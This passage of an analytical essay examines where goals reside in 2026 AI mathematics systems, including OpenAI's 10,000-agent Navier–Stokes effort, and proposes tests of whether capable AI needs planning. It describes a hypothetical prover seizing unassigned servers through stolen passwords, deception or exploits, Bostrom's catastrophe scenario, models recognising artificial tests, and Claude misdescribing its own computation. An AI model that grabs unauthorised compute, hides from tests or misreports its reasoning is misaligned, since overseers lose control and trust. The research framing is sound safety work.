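In the Riemann hypothesis project, either Claude or Alpöge must have chosen each change of course. In a system with thousands of agents, or with separate programs for proposing and checking, the goal could be in many more places. One part might keep track of the theorem and direct the others, or each part might do a narrow job, with none tracking the overall goal.

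### Six roles

A system that discovers mathematics has to set the objective, split it up, propose answers, check them, remember earlier work and decide when to stop. One part can fill several of these roles. A proposer or a checker can work from local instructions, but splitting a problem well and knowing when to abandon an approach usually require knowing the objective, so those are the roles to examine for planning.

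Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a simple design built on the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. It can search the web to check theorems and references, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists its three parts as a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator writes a solution, the verifier looks for mistakes, and the reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the solution or the system runs out of attempts.

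Google's AI co-mathematician, introduced in May 2026, gives people a larger role. A mathematician discusses a research goal with a coordinating agent, which divides the work among other agents that search the literature, run computations and attempt proofs. The workspace records failed hypotheses. The mathematician can redirect the work while it is under way.

OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was far larger.

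| Role | Aletheia | AI co-mathematician | Navier–Stokes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The people who supply the problem | A mathematician, with help from the system | OpenAI's researchers |
| Splitting it up | The model, within each attempt | The coordinating agent, which the mathematician can overrule | Researchers between groups, agents within them |
| Proposing | Generator and reviser | Specialized agents and the mathematician | Agents |
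| Checking | Verifier, then human experts | Reviewing agents and the mathematician | Agents, then another model using Lean |
| Remembering | The current draft and the verifier's criticisms | A shared workspace | Messages, plus digests of each group's ideas |
| Stopping | The verifier's approval or a limit on attempts | Mostly the mathematician | Researchers, at least for the problems they dropped |

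People set the objective in all three systems, but a system can end up working toward something slightly different. For example, most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to the problems on Bloom's list did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. In practice, it was looking for an argument that its verifier would accept, and the verifier judged arguments against the question as written.

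### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If $u$ is its velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B are the claims that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically, respectively. Versions C and D are the claims that, in those same two settings, some smooth force and smooth starting flow lead to a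 breakdown.

Blowups are easy to produce if the force can become infinite too. We could write down almost any velocity that blows up, substitute it into the equation and calculate the force it requires. Versions C and D are hard because the flow's enormous terms must cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company chose this target. On September 1, its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since August 28, and its results were so good that they decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

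The researchers gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some worked on easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that they can. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

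The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof of versions C and D on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. Most of the agents probably worked for much less time than that, because the effort began with roughly 100 and grew. On Navier–Stokes alone, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is around 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents seem to have worked mostly on their own. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

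GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a proof in Lean. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that this code does not match the proof in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, the part of the system meant to check the proof also proposed a different one.

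### What researchers passed between the groups

Agents could talk only within their own group, so the researchers passed ideas between groups. They first shared the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, which they put into new prompts. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and that the group that solved the problem received such guidance. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

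The agents apparently supplied the mathematics, while people decided when and with whom to share it. If two groups each have half of an argument, someone who notices that the halves fit together makes an important contribution without writing any mathematics. Codex may have done most of the noticing here, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the digests or explain how much people edited them.

Outside descriptions differ in how much they emphasize the mathematicians' role. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, says that mathematicians coordinated the process without shaping its content. Both could be right if choosing which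 ideas to spread doesn't count as shaping the content.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumors turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who was working with him in his spare time. They had been studying related equations for about a year, using Claude and Codex. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* dates their proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force to August 15, and its verification in Lean to August 22.

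Their method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) describes it, one adds a small, localized, rapidly varying correction to a flow, lets the slower parts of the flow amplify it exponentially until it takes over, and then adds the next one.

On September 3 Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumors probably referred to this personal project, not an Anthropic one. Three days later he learned in a call that OpenAI had a Navier–Stokes proof. The night before OpenAI's announcement, he released the pair's unfinished papers with an angry statement saying that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work and had used an approach that "almost nobody" else was pursuing. By his account, OpenAI offered to let him write up the full result, but without Alpöge as a coauthor. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*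 argues that, whatever the details, spending millions to overtake an academic with promising early results breaks mathematicians' norms.

Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem, and says it offered them a joint announcement. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports Bubeck's claim that the agents solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but adds that the agents' Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

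Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing the rumors, but they have not settled whether the pair's ideas could have reached the model through its training. Buckmaster says he asked about this and got no answer, though he says he is not making an accusation. OpenAI denies that anyone looked up user data to solve the problem. It says its models may have improved partly through anonymized records of the pair's work with its products, but considers this unlikely.

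The similar method is fairly weak evidence of copying, because two of the four official versions involve a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach before either project used it. But reading a log of the run cannot rule out an influence through training, as Aletheia's solution to problem 1089 showed. The dispute leaves some doubt about who filled the proposing role. There is much less doubt about who chose the objective, because OpenAI says its researchers did, partly because of rumors about someone else's success.

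OpenAI's result left version A undecided, because a fluid might blow up under some force but never without one. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no force at all, which would be a stronger result. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then converts it into an exact one. He thinks the paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof. The paper comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. But in the week after its release, Hindustan Times, in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, found no report of an outside check, and Buckmaster and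 Alpöge had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Naming the roles shows where a goal could be, but we also need a test for whether a given part, or the whole system, is pursuing one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a mouse runs right to reach some cheese, and we then make the floor so icy that setting off to the left usually sends it sliding to the right. If the mouse learns about the ice and starts setting off to the left, it was choosing its direction to reach the cheese, but if it keeps setting off to the right, it was following a habit.

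This definition makes the consequentialism claim easier to test, because it replaces a question about a system's internal workings with an experiment. The result depends on how long the system gets to adapt. A trained model might behave rigidly from day to day but quite differently if its developers retrained it in the changed world. In that case the adaptation would happen in training, much as the search for FERMAT's scoring programs took into account outcomes that the finished programs never predicted.

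Matt MacDermott, who debated Gillen about context-dependent goals, worked with James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt on a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among $k$ options, with a goal expressed as a utility function $U$, the score is

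$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big] - \log_2 \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the option the system picks, and $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary chooser that favors useful options more strongly as $\beta$ rises. This chooser has *maximum entropy*, meaning it is as random as it can be while still achieving a given level of success. The formula uses the value of $\beta$ that best fits the real system.

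Suppose that a coordinating program has to give the next day of computing time to one of four approaches to a theorem. Only one approach will work, so $U$ is 1 for that approach and 0 for the others. If the program picks the right approach with probability $q$, the best-fitting chooser does too, and the score is

$$2 + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{3}.$$

| How often the program picks the right approach | Score in bits |
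|---|---|
| 25 percent (guessing) | 0 |
| 70 percent | 0.64 |
| 90 percent | 1.37 |
| 100 percent | 2 |

A program that always picks the first approach on the list would also score 2 bits if the right approach always happened to come first. If we shuffle the list before each choice, that program's score falls to 0, while a program that evaluates the approaches still scores 2 bits. The measure therefore has to be taken across varied situations, as Kenton's definition also requires.

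The score also depends on which goals we consider. Shah's robot, which only twitches, would get a perfect score for the goal of twitching in exactly that way. To get a useful answer, we have to name plausible goals beforehand, such as proving the theorem or acquiring more computers, and compare their scores. Because the scores of separate choices add up, a project with 1,000 choices like this one could reach 2,000 bits, so a high total may reflect a long project made of simple choices.

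A weak system can fail at a task however hard it tries, so Tom Everitt and colleagues compared language models with what their own skills should allow. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), the models had to do things like measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument and then build a tall tower from them. The researchers tested the component skills separately and used the results to predict how well each model could do on the full task. Suppose that random choices would give a tower of 20 centimeters, that a model's skills should allow 30, and that its tower reaches 27. The model has then used

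$$\frac{27 - 20}{30 - 20} = 70 \text{ percent}$$

of its ability. Most of the models fell short of full use, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. This fits Price and Barreto's discovery that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it nobody knew the answer, although they saw a larger effect. But the study used models from 2025 or earlier and tasks much simpler than research.

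### Replacing one part at a time

These tests treat a system as a single unit. To locate the goal within a system, we can replace one part with something that does the same routine job but has no information about the objective. We then change the situation so that the old course of action no longer achieves the objective, and see whether the system still adapts. In AlphaEvolve, for instance, the search would still produce programs that improve on the same score if we swapped in a different language model, but a different scoring program would change which programs it favors.

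To find which part of a system holds the goal, we can replace a part and compare how well the system chooses what to do next. A drop in overall performance isn't enough. Without Lean, a system might accept false proofs but could still choose steps that lead toward the theorem. In the example with four approaches, suppose that replacing the agents that write proofs leaves the score at 1.37 bits, while replacing the coordinating program with a random one brings it to 0. The coordinating program would then be the part that directs the work toward the theorem. If two parts each keep track of the objective, replacing only one of them would show nothing.

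OpenAI carried out one substitution by accident when it switched its agents to a newer version of the model during the Navier–Stokes effort, and the work continued toward the same theorem. This suggests that the objective was in the prompts and messages given to the new version, and that no agent needed to have held it from the start. But both versions came from the same training run, so they would also have shared any tendencies it had produced.

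The researchers pass Kenton's test. When the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look more promising, they moved agents to it, and presumably would have moved them elsewhere if another problem had looked better. Nobody replaced the researchers with a fixed rule, so we don't know whether the agents would have made the same decision if they could have chosen among problems.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by Shurui Liu of Stanford, contains the closest thing to a planned series of substitutions. Liu helped build the systems he compares. One of them, Danus, imitates a research group. A main agent plans and assigns work but does no mathematics, several workers each try to prove one small claim at a time, and a fresh copy of a verifier checks each claim. The tools enforce this division. For example, the main agent cannot add a claim to the record of proved facts, and a worker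 cannot decide that its own claim is true. A worker sees only its assignment, a summary of the group's notes and any facts it looks up.

Liu reports a problem about matroids, which generalize linear independence. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on it alone, and a simpler system with one author and one referee failed three times. Danus, a system with a main agent and 7 workers, solved it in about five days. The workers proved 3,157 facts, but the theorem needed only 499 of them. Replacing a worker should matter little as long as the new one can prove things. Nobody has reported replacing the main agent with a random scheduler, and doing so would probably leave the workers proving facts that are true but irrelevant.

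Liu's simpler system, Rethlas, shows how narrow a proving agent's objective can be. Liu and his colleagues asked it about one conjecture on certain polynomials, and it found a counterexample in about five hours. The researchers then turned the construction into a general method, which also refuted a second conjecture. Rethlas had solved the assigned problem but did not identify the construction's relevance to the second one, as we would expect of task-bounded planning.

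### When the whole system is the agent

We could conclude that the whole system is an agent even though no part of it is. Kenton's definition allows this, because it depends only on how a system's behavior responds to changes. A company can pursue a market for decades while its employees come and go, and most of them could not state its strategy. For the consequentialism claim, this conclusion would mean that combining narrow services, as Drexler proposes, spreads planning across the services and the people who connect them rather than removing it.

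Where the goal sits depends heavily on where we draw the system's boundary. If the Navier–Stokes system consists only of the agents and their messages, every outcome that OpenAI describes them pursuing lay inside the task. If it also includes the researchers, the system reacted to rumors about other people's success, increased its number of agents about a hundredfold and negotiated over credit. Yudkowsky's side expects a capable system to plan over world outcomes in this way, including resources and other people's actions, but here the researchers did all of that planning.

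Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing machinery. The Navier–Stokes effort also gained much more computing power once its target looked reachable. The rise from 100 to 10,000 agents does not by itself show whether people or agents decided to expand. Who made that decision is the most important thing to know for safety, because people who assign the computers can also take them away.

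### When one model fills every role

The other possibility is that a capable enough model takes over most of the roles and makes the scaffold unnecessary. The unit distance disproof came from a model without a special scaffold, and OpenAI says the same of nearly all its October manuscripts. Liu has also seen scaffolds shrink. He reports that Danus limits the performance of stronger models, so its developers rebuilt it for GPT-6 Astra as a system called Pharos. They removed an outside expert model that Danus had consulted. Workers that had spent about ten minutes on each small fact now spent one to two hours on a harder one, so the model was doing some of the splitting that the scaffold had done before.

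Much of the scaffold remained in Pharos. Its main agent records every approach and its status so that workers don't lose track of which approach they are following. Three mathematicians had failed to get GPT-6 Astra Pro to solve a problem in algebraic geometry through its chat interface, despite many rounds of guidance. Pharos, running on GPT-6 Astra, solved it in just under 20 hours without human help. It explored seven approaches and combined two of them in the proof. In another run, experts gave it hints at the start, and it found the same proof in under 12 hours. Each figure comes from a single run. Pharos also used seven workers and a main agent, so its advantage over the chat interface may have come from more computing as well as better organization.

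Liu expects the parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses to disappear, and the parts that manage information to last longer. A project too long for a model to take in at once will need some kind of external memory. Checking may also stay separate, because a checker that has not seen how a proof was developed is less likely to repeat its author's mistakes. Leading models checked a draft about elliptic curves for twelve rounds and found no error, but a system that separates proposing errors from confirming them then found one. A separate checker can still be a fresh copy of the same model, so one model could fill every role except setting the objective, even if no single copy fills them all.

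The two possibilities are compatible. As models improve, more of the planning could move from people and scaffolds into individual model calls, while the whole system stays just as goal-directed. This would not give the model aims outside its task, but it would make such aims harder to rule out. Developers can read the messages between separate parts, and they can stop an agent from doing something by withholding a tool, as Danus does with its main agent. If one model splits the problem, chooses the approach and decides when to stop within a single answer, developers can't block those decisions by withholding a tool.

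## Observations that would decide the question

Some people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before Alpöge and Claude proved it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagines people telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It obeys by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked in the process. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the problem is the Riemann hypothesis. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

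According to Bostrom's book, even a task with a definite end could lead to unlimited demand for computers, because a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. It always has some use for more hardware to check its answer.

Soon after Alpöge's announcement in November 2026, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

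Yudkowsky and Bostrom made different points. A canary indicates a level of capability. Mowshowitz quotes a December 2024 post in which Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way already, because the news was bound to come. The post doesn't discuss what goals such an AI would have. In November he worried that the same methods would make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

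Bostrom's story is about planning over world outcomes, but it assumes that the AI is already superintelligent, that it has the power to rebuild the solar system, and that its makers have given it the wrong goal. He never claims that proving a theorem requires such an agent. Neither side expected a 2026 model to rebuild the solar system, so Claude's not doing so is hardly evidence. Ngo's guess that the argument for dangerous agency would fail for the Riemann hypothesis looks more plausible than it did, although a person with a lasting aim was involved throughout.

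### How far an observation should move opinion

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Just before it appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted a date of about 2035, and as recently as July they had predicted the 2040s. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. A surprise helps to decide between two views only if one of them made it less surprising than the other did. The date mostly surprised believers and doubters of the consequentialism claim alike, so it does little to decide between them.

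If $C$ is the claim and $E$ is an observation, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The last fraction does all the work. Here is an example with invented numbers, for someone who starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false:

| Invented observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Even odds become |
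|---|---|---|---|
| A system proves a famous conjecture | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 to 1 |
| A stuck prover takes over computers that nobody assigned to it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |

The first observation raises this person's confidence from 50 to 57 percent, and the second raises it from 50 to 91 percent. Eight independent observations of the first kind would raise it about as much as one of the second, since $(4/3)^8$ is almost exactly 10, but eight theorems from the same model are not independent.

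The absence of an event is also evidence, though usually weaker. If the stuck prover never takes over any computers, the odds on the claim become 0.5 to 0.95, or about 1.9 to 1 against it.

An observation helps decide whether capable AI needs agentic planning if the two sides would have given it very different probabilities beforehand. Most of the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, however impressive, were not observations of this kind, so they should not have changed anyone's view much.

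### Five tests

| Test | What defenders of the claim expect | What doubters expect | Main confounder | Reading it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level results without outcome-based reinforcement learning | Failure, or success only through planning copied from people | Success, given enough attempts | The model learned from text by people who plan | Research requires planning |
| Research programs that a system chose and others later found fruitful | Choices that change with the predicted consequences | Choices by taste alone | Large numbers of attempts | Research requires planning |
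| Look-ahead inside a model, shown by intervening on it | Hard proofs fail without it | Hard proofs survive without it | The plan may be somewhere else | Both |
| Transfer from mathematics to planning in the world | Large gains from mathematical training alone | Small gains | Companies train models on everything at once | Training produces planning |
| Pursuit of resources or influence beyond the problem | A stuck system looks for more, and keeps looking | It works with what it has, or stops | Other training may suppress the behavior | Training produces planning |

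Either of the first two tests could refute the idea that research requires planning, but only in combination with the third, because a theorem alone doesn't show whether planning produced it. The last two tests are about what training tends to produce, so they require many systems. They are also the only tests that directly address planning over world outcomes.

### Research without rewards for outcomes

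*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards a model when its final answer or proof is correct, however it got there. Many people who expect training to produce planners think this kind will, particularly when the reward comes long after the actions that led to it. In the dialogue with MacDermott, Gillen says that a system first learns something close to memorization, and that it takes millions of very different scenarios to push it toward general habits of search.

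A fair test would start with two copies of a model that has only learned to predict text, and give one of them outcome-based training. Both would then try the same open problems, with the same checker and the same total amount of computing. If MacDermott is right about how much stored habits can achieve, the copy without outcome-based training might do well by combining tactics it had learned from people.

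Yang Yue and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison in 2025, using contest mathematics and programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the models with outcome-based training did better. With hundreds of attempts, the models without it solved at least as many problems, and often more. The arithmetic makes this less strange than it sounds. If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is

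$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994.$$

The reward training seems mostly to have made good solutions more frequent rather than adding new ones. But contest answers are often single numbers, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning, and nobody has shown the same pattern for research problems.

The best research example so far is probably FunSearch's cap set. Its developers reported that their results did not depend much on which language model they used, as long as it had learned from enough code, so the model didn't need special training in mathematical discovery. There was still pressure toward an outcome, but it came from the loop around the model. The unit distance disproof doesn't qualify, because OpenAI has used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since 2024.

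The confounder is hard to remove. Human writing is full of people making plans, and a model that predicts such writing well may have learned to plan from it. Recent text adds a second problem, because much of it came from models that did get outcome-based training. Using only older text would fix the second problem but not the first. If a model trained this way succeeded, it would show that research does not require rewards for outcomes, but it could still require planning.

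### Programs of research that a system chose

The second test would extend blind judging from single questions to whole research programs. A system would have to choose one series of connected questions and commit to it before seeing how the work turned out. Mathematicians would judge the results years later.

Success alone would not distinguish planning from taste, but a change in the circumstances might. Suppose we tell half the copies of the system that another group will publish the answer to their first question next month. Taste, as a score $I(q, S)$, depends only on the question and the present state of mathematics, and neither has changed. A planner that uses $V(q)$ should lose interest, because its own work would now make almost no difference to what follows. (It could also have learned from human writing to avoid questions that someone else is about to answer, so the experiment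 would need less familiar changes as well.)

Claude's work on the zeta function in August 2026 comes closest to a real case. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, the employee who started it, left the mathematical choices to the model, which began by generating and trying 650 ideas. Over two sessions, Claude produced 31 million tokens and found a new lower bound in an area where earlier progress was decades old.

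Mathematicians took the result seriously. James Maynard of Oxford said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Sutherland says the work shows that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

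Sutherland is right that nobody gave Claude this particular problem. But Sumner picked the Riemann hypothesis, and earlier mathematicians had already decided that the quantity Claude improved was worth improving. Claude chose among the available approaches, which is a real research decision, though a much smaller one than choosing a research program. It's too early to say what the result will lead to.

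A system could look wiser than it is by producing many results. Live Science points out that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem. If one in a thousand were fruitful by luck, 200,000 variations would include 200 successes, more than most mathematics departments can claim. The system therefore has to commit to one research program at the start. Publicity could also distort the result if mathematicians follow up a question because an AI asked it.

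### Looking for look-ahead inside a model

Interpretability researchers might find a pattern of activity inside a neural network that corresponds to a future step, but the pattern could be a by-product that the network never uses. To get causal evidence, they have to change the pattern and see whether the earlier steps change to match.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it to write rhyming couplets. In one case, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". Such insertions worked for about 70 percent of the poems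 sampled.

This is planning in a fairly full sense, because the model chose the words in the middle of the line to lead to the word at the end. Nobody had programmed it to do this, and writing verse one word at a time doesn't obviously require it. But the plan was only a few words long and didn't extend beyond the poem.

Game-playing networks provide longer examples. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a network from the chess program Leela that can choose strong moves without a search program. They picked puzzles in which the right move now depends on the same player's next move. The network became much worse at choosing the first move when they interfered with what it stored about the square where the later move would land. Interfering with most other squares had much less effect. They could also read the later move from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy.

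This might be because Leela was trained to imitate the results of a search program. A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, is better evidence that training produces planning, because it learned by trial and error, with rewards for solving levels and no search program to copy. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that the network forms an internal plan of where it will push each box. When they altered the plan, the network generally followed the altered version. Its plans also improved when it had extra time to compute before moving.

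The results for ordinary text are weaker. In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine compared two explanations for why a model's activity at one word contains information about later words. The model might be preparing for those words, or the information might also be useful for the current word. They trained versions of a model without rewarding preparation. A small model trained this way performed almost as well as one trained normally, which favors the second explanation, but larger models seemed to prepare more.

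None of these experiments involved research mathematics. A similar one could use a theorem with two known proofs, each through a different lemma. Before the model has written anything, researchers would look for a pattern that corresponds to one lemma, replace it with the pattern for the other, and see whether the opening steps of the proof change. If they do, the model looks ahead. To find out whether it needs to look ahead, researchers would have to disable that ability while leaving its algebra and short deductions intact. If the model still proved hard theorems, the result would count heavily against the strong reading of the claim.

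A model that reasons at length may put its plan in the text it writes for itself, where the plan is much easier to edit. The unit distance model wrote that number fields deserved a closer look. OpenAI could restart the model many times from just before that sentence, keeping the sentence in half the runs and replacing it with a suggestion to look elsewhere in the others. If the success rate stayed the same, that would suggest the sentence did little to guide the model's work.

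Asking the model how it solved a problem would not be a good substitute for examining its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one internal pathway for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

### From theorems to weddings

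The fourth test is whether a system that learns to plan proofs also learns to plan other things. Yudkowsky's remark implies that much of this ability would transfer, at least to work with a clear test of success. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, goes further in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that other fields have needed specialized knowledge and context, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

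Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming. Models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, which involves other people's wishes, a budget and caterers who may cancel. No program can check such a plan in advance.

To settle this, researchers would need to take two copies of one model, train only one of them further on formal proofs, and then give both the same projects involving people and money. Comparing successive commercial models won't settle it. Companies train the same model on proofs, code and office work, so it can improve at all three without any transfer between them.

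In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other skills. They found that many models with strong mathematics scores had improved little at other tasks. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The model often got worse at other tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but it improved at several other kinds of task when it learned from rewards for correct answers.

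This evidence partly supports both sides. Transfer does happen, and it happened most with the kind of training we would expect from Gillen's argument. But the other tasks were mainly written questions and puzzles, which are very different from managing a project among people who have their own plans. Better performance on them would also show only ability, since a model could become excellent at planning weddings without being inclined to plan anything it wasn't asked to.

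### Reaching outside the problem

The last test measures inclination. Gillen thinks a research system that ran short of computing power would look for sources and find that some server has the processors it needs. It would then search for passwords, ask people for access, try to trick them into giving it, or exploit a program that it was allowed to run. If one method failed, it would try another or find a way to do without.

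One of these methods, asking for more computers, is acceptable, since a good employee would do the same. A test that counted every request as power-seeking would therefore catch the wrong behavior. A better test would measure what the system does after a request is refused.

Researchers could give a system a theorem that is too hard to prove within its compute budget, on a simulated network with an idle server that belongs to someone else. In a second group of runs, the budget would be large enough. If the system used the server just as often in these runs, it would be acting from habit, since it would not need the server to prove the theorem. The researchers would then block whichever route the system took first.

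That last step is necessary because MacDermott's view allows for some bad behavior. He imagines a model that learns a few unwelcome strategies during research training, some of them unnoticed by its developers, but never searches everything it knows for ways to reach its goal. One misused server would be consistent with that. Gillen sets a higher standard for what he calls *robust planning*. The system has to get past a variety of obstacles it has never met, and we need to know enough about its training to be sure that it isn't repeating something it learned there. A system that met this standard while trying to gain control of someone else's computers would be very hard for MacDermott to explain.

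No published work on mathematical systems closely resembles this experiment. People assigned the computers in the Navier–Stokes effort, and FrontierMath Erdős has no network for a stuck system to explore. In 2026, agents exceeded their authorized scope in some tasks outside mathematics, so a research system might do the same.

A clean record would also need to be a long one. If 100 independent runs contain no case of the behavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, because

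$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048.$$

In a project with 10,000 agents, a 3 percent rate would mean about 300 of them.

A negative result would also be difficult to interpret because developers train their models to stay within their instructions, and a capable model may recognize an artificial test. If the model left the server alone, mathematical training might not produce such behavior, or later training might have suppressed it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the model after its mathematical training but before the later training. AI companies would have to run this test themselves or give outsiders access much earlier than they usually do.
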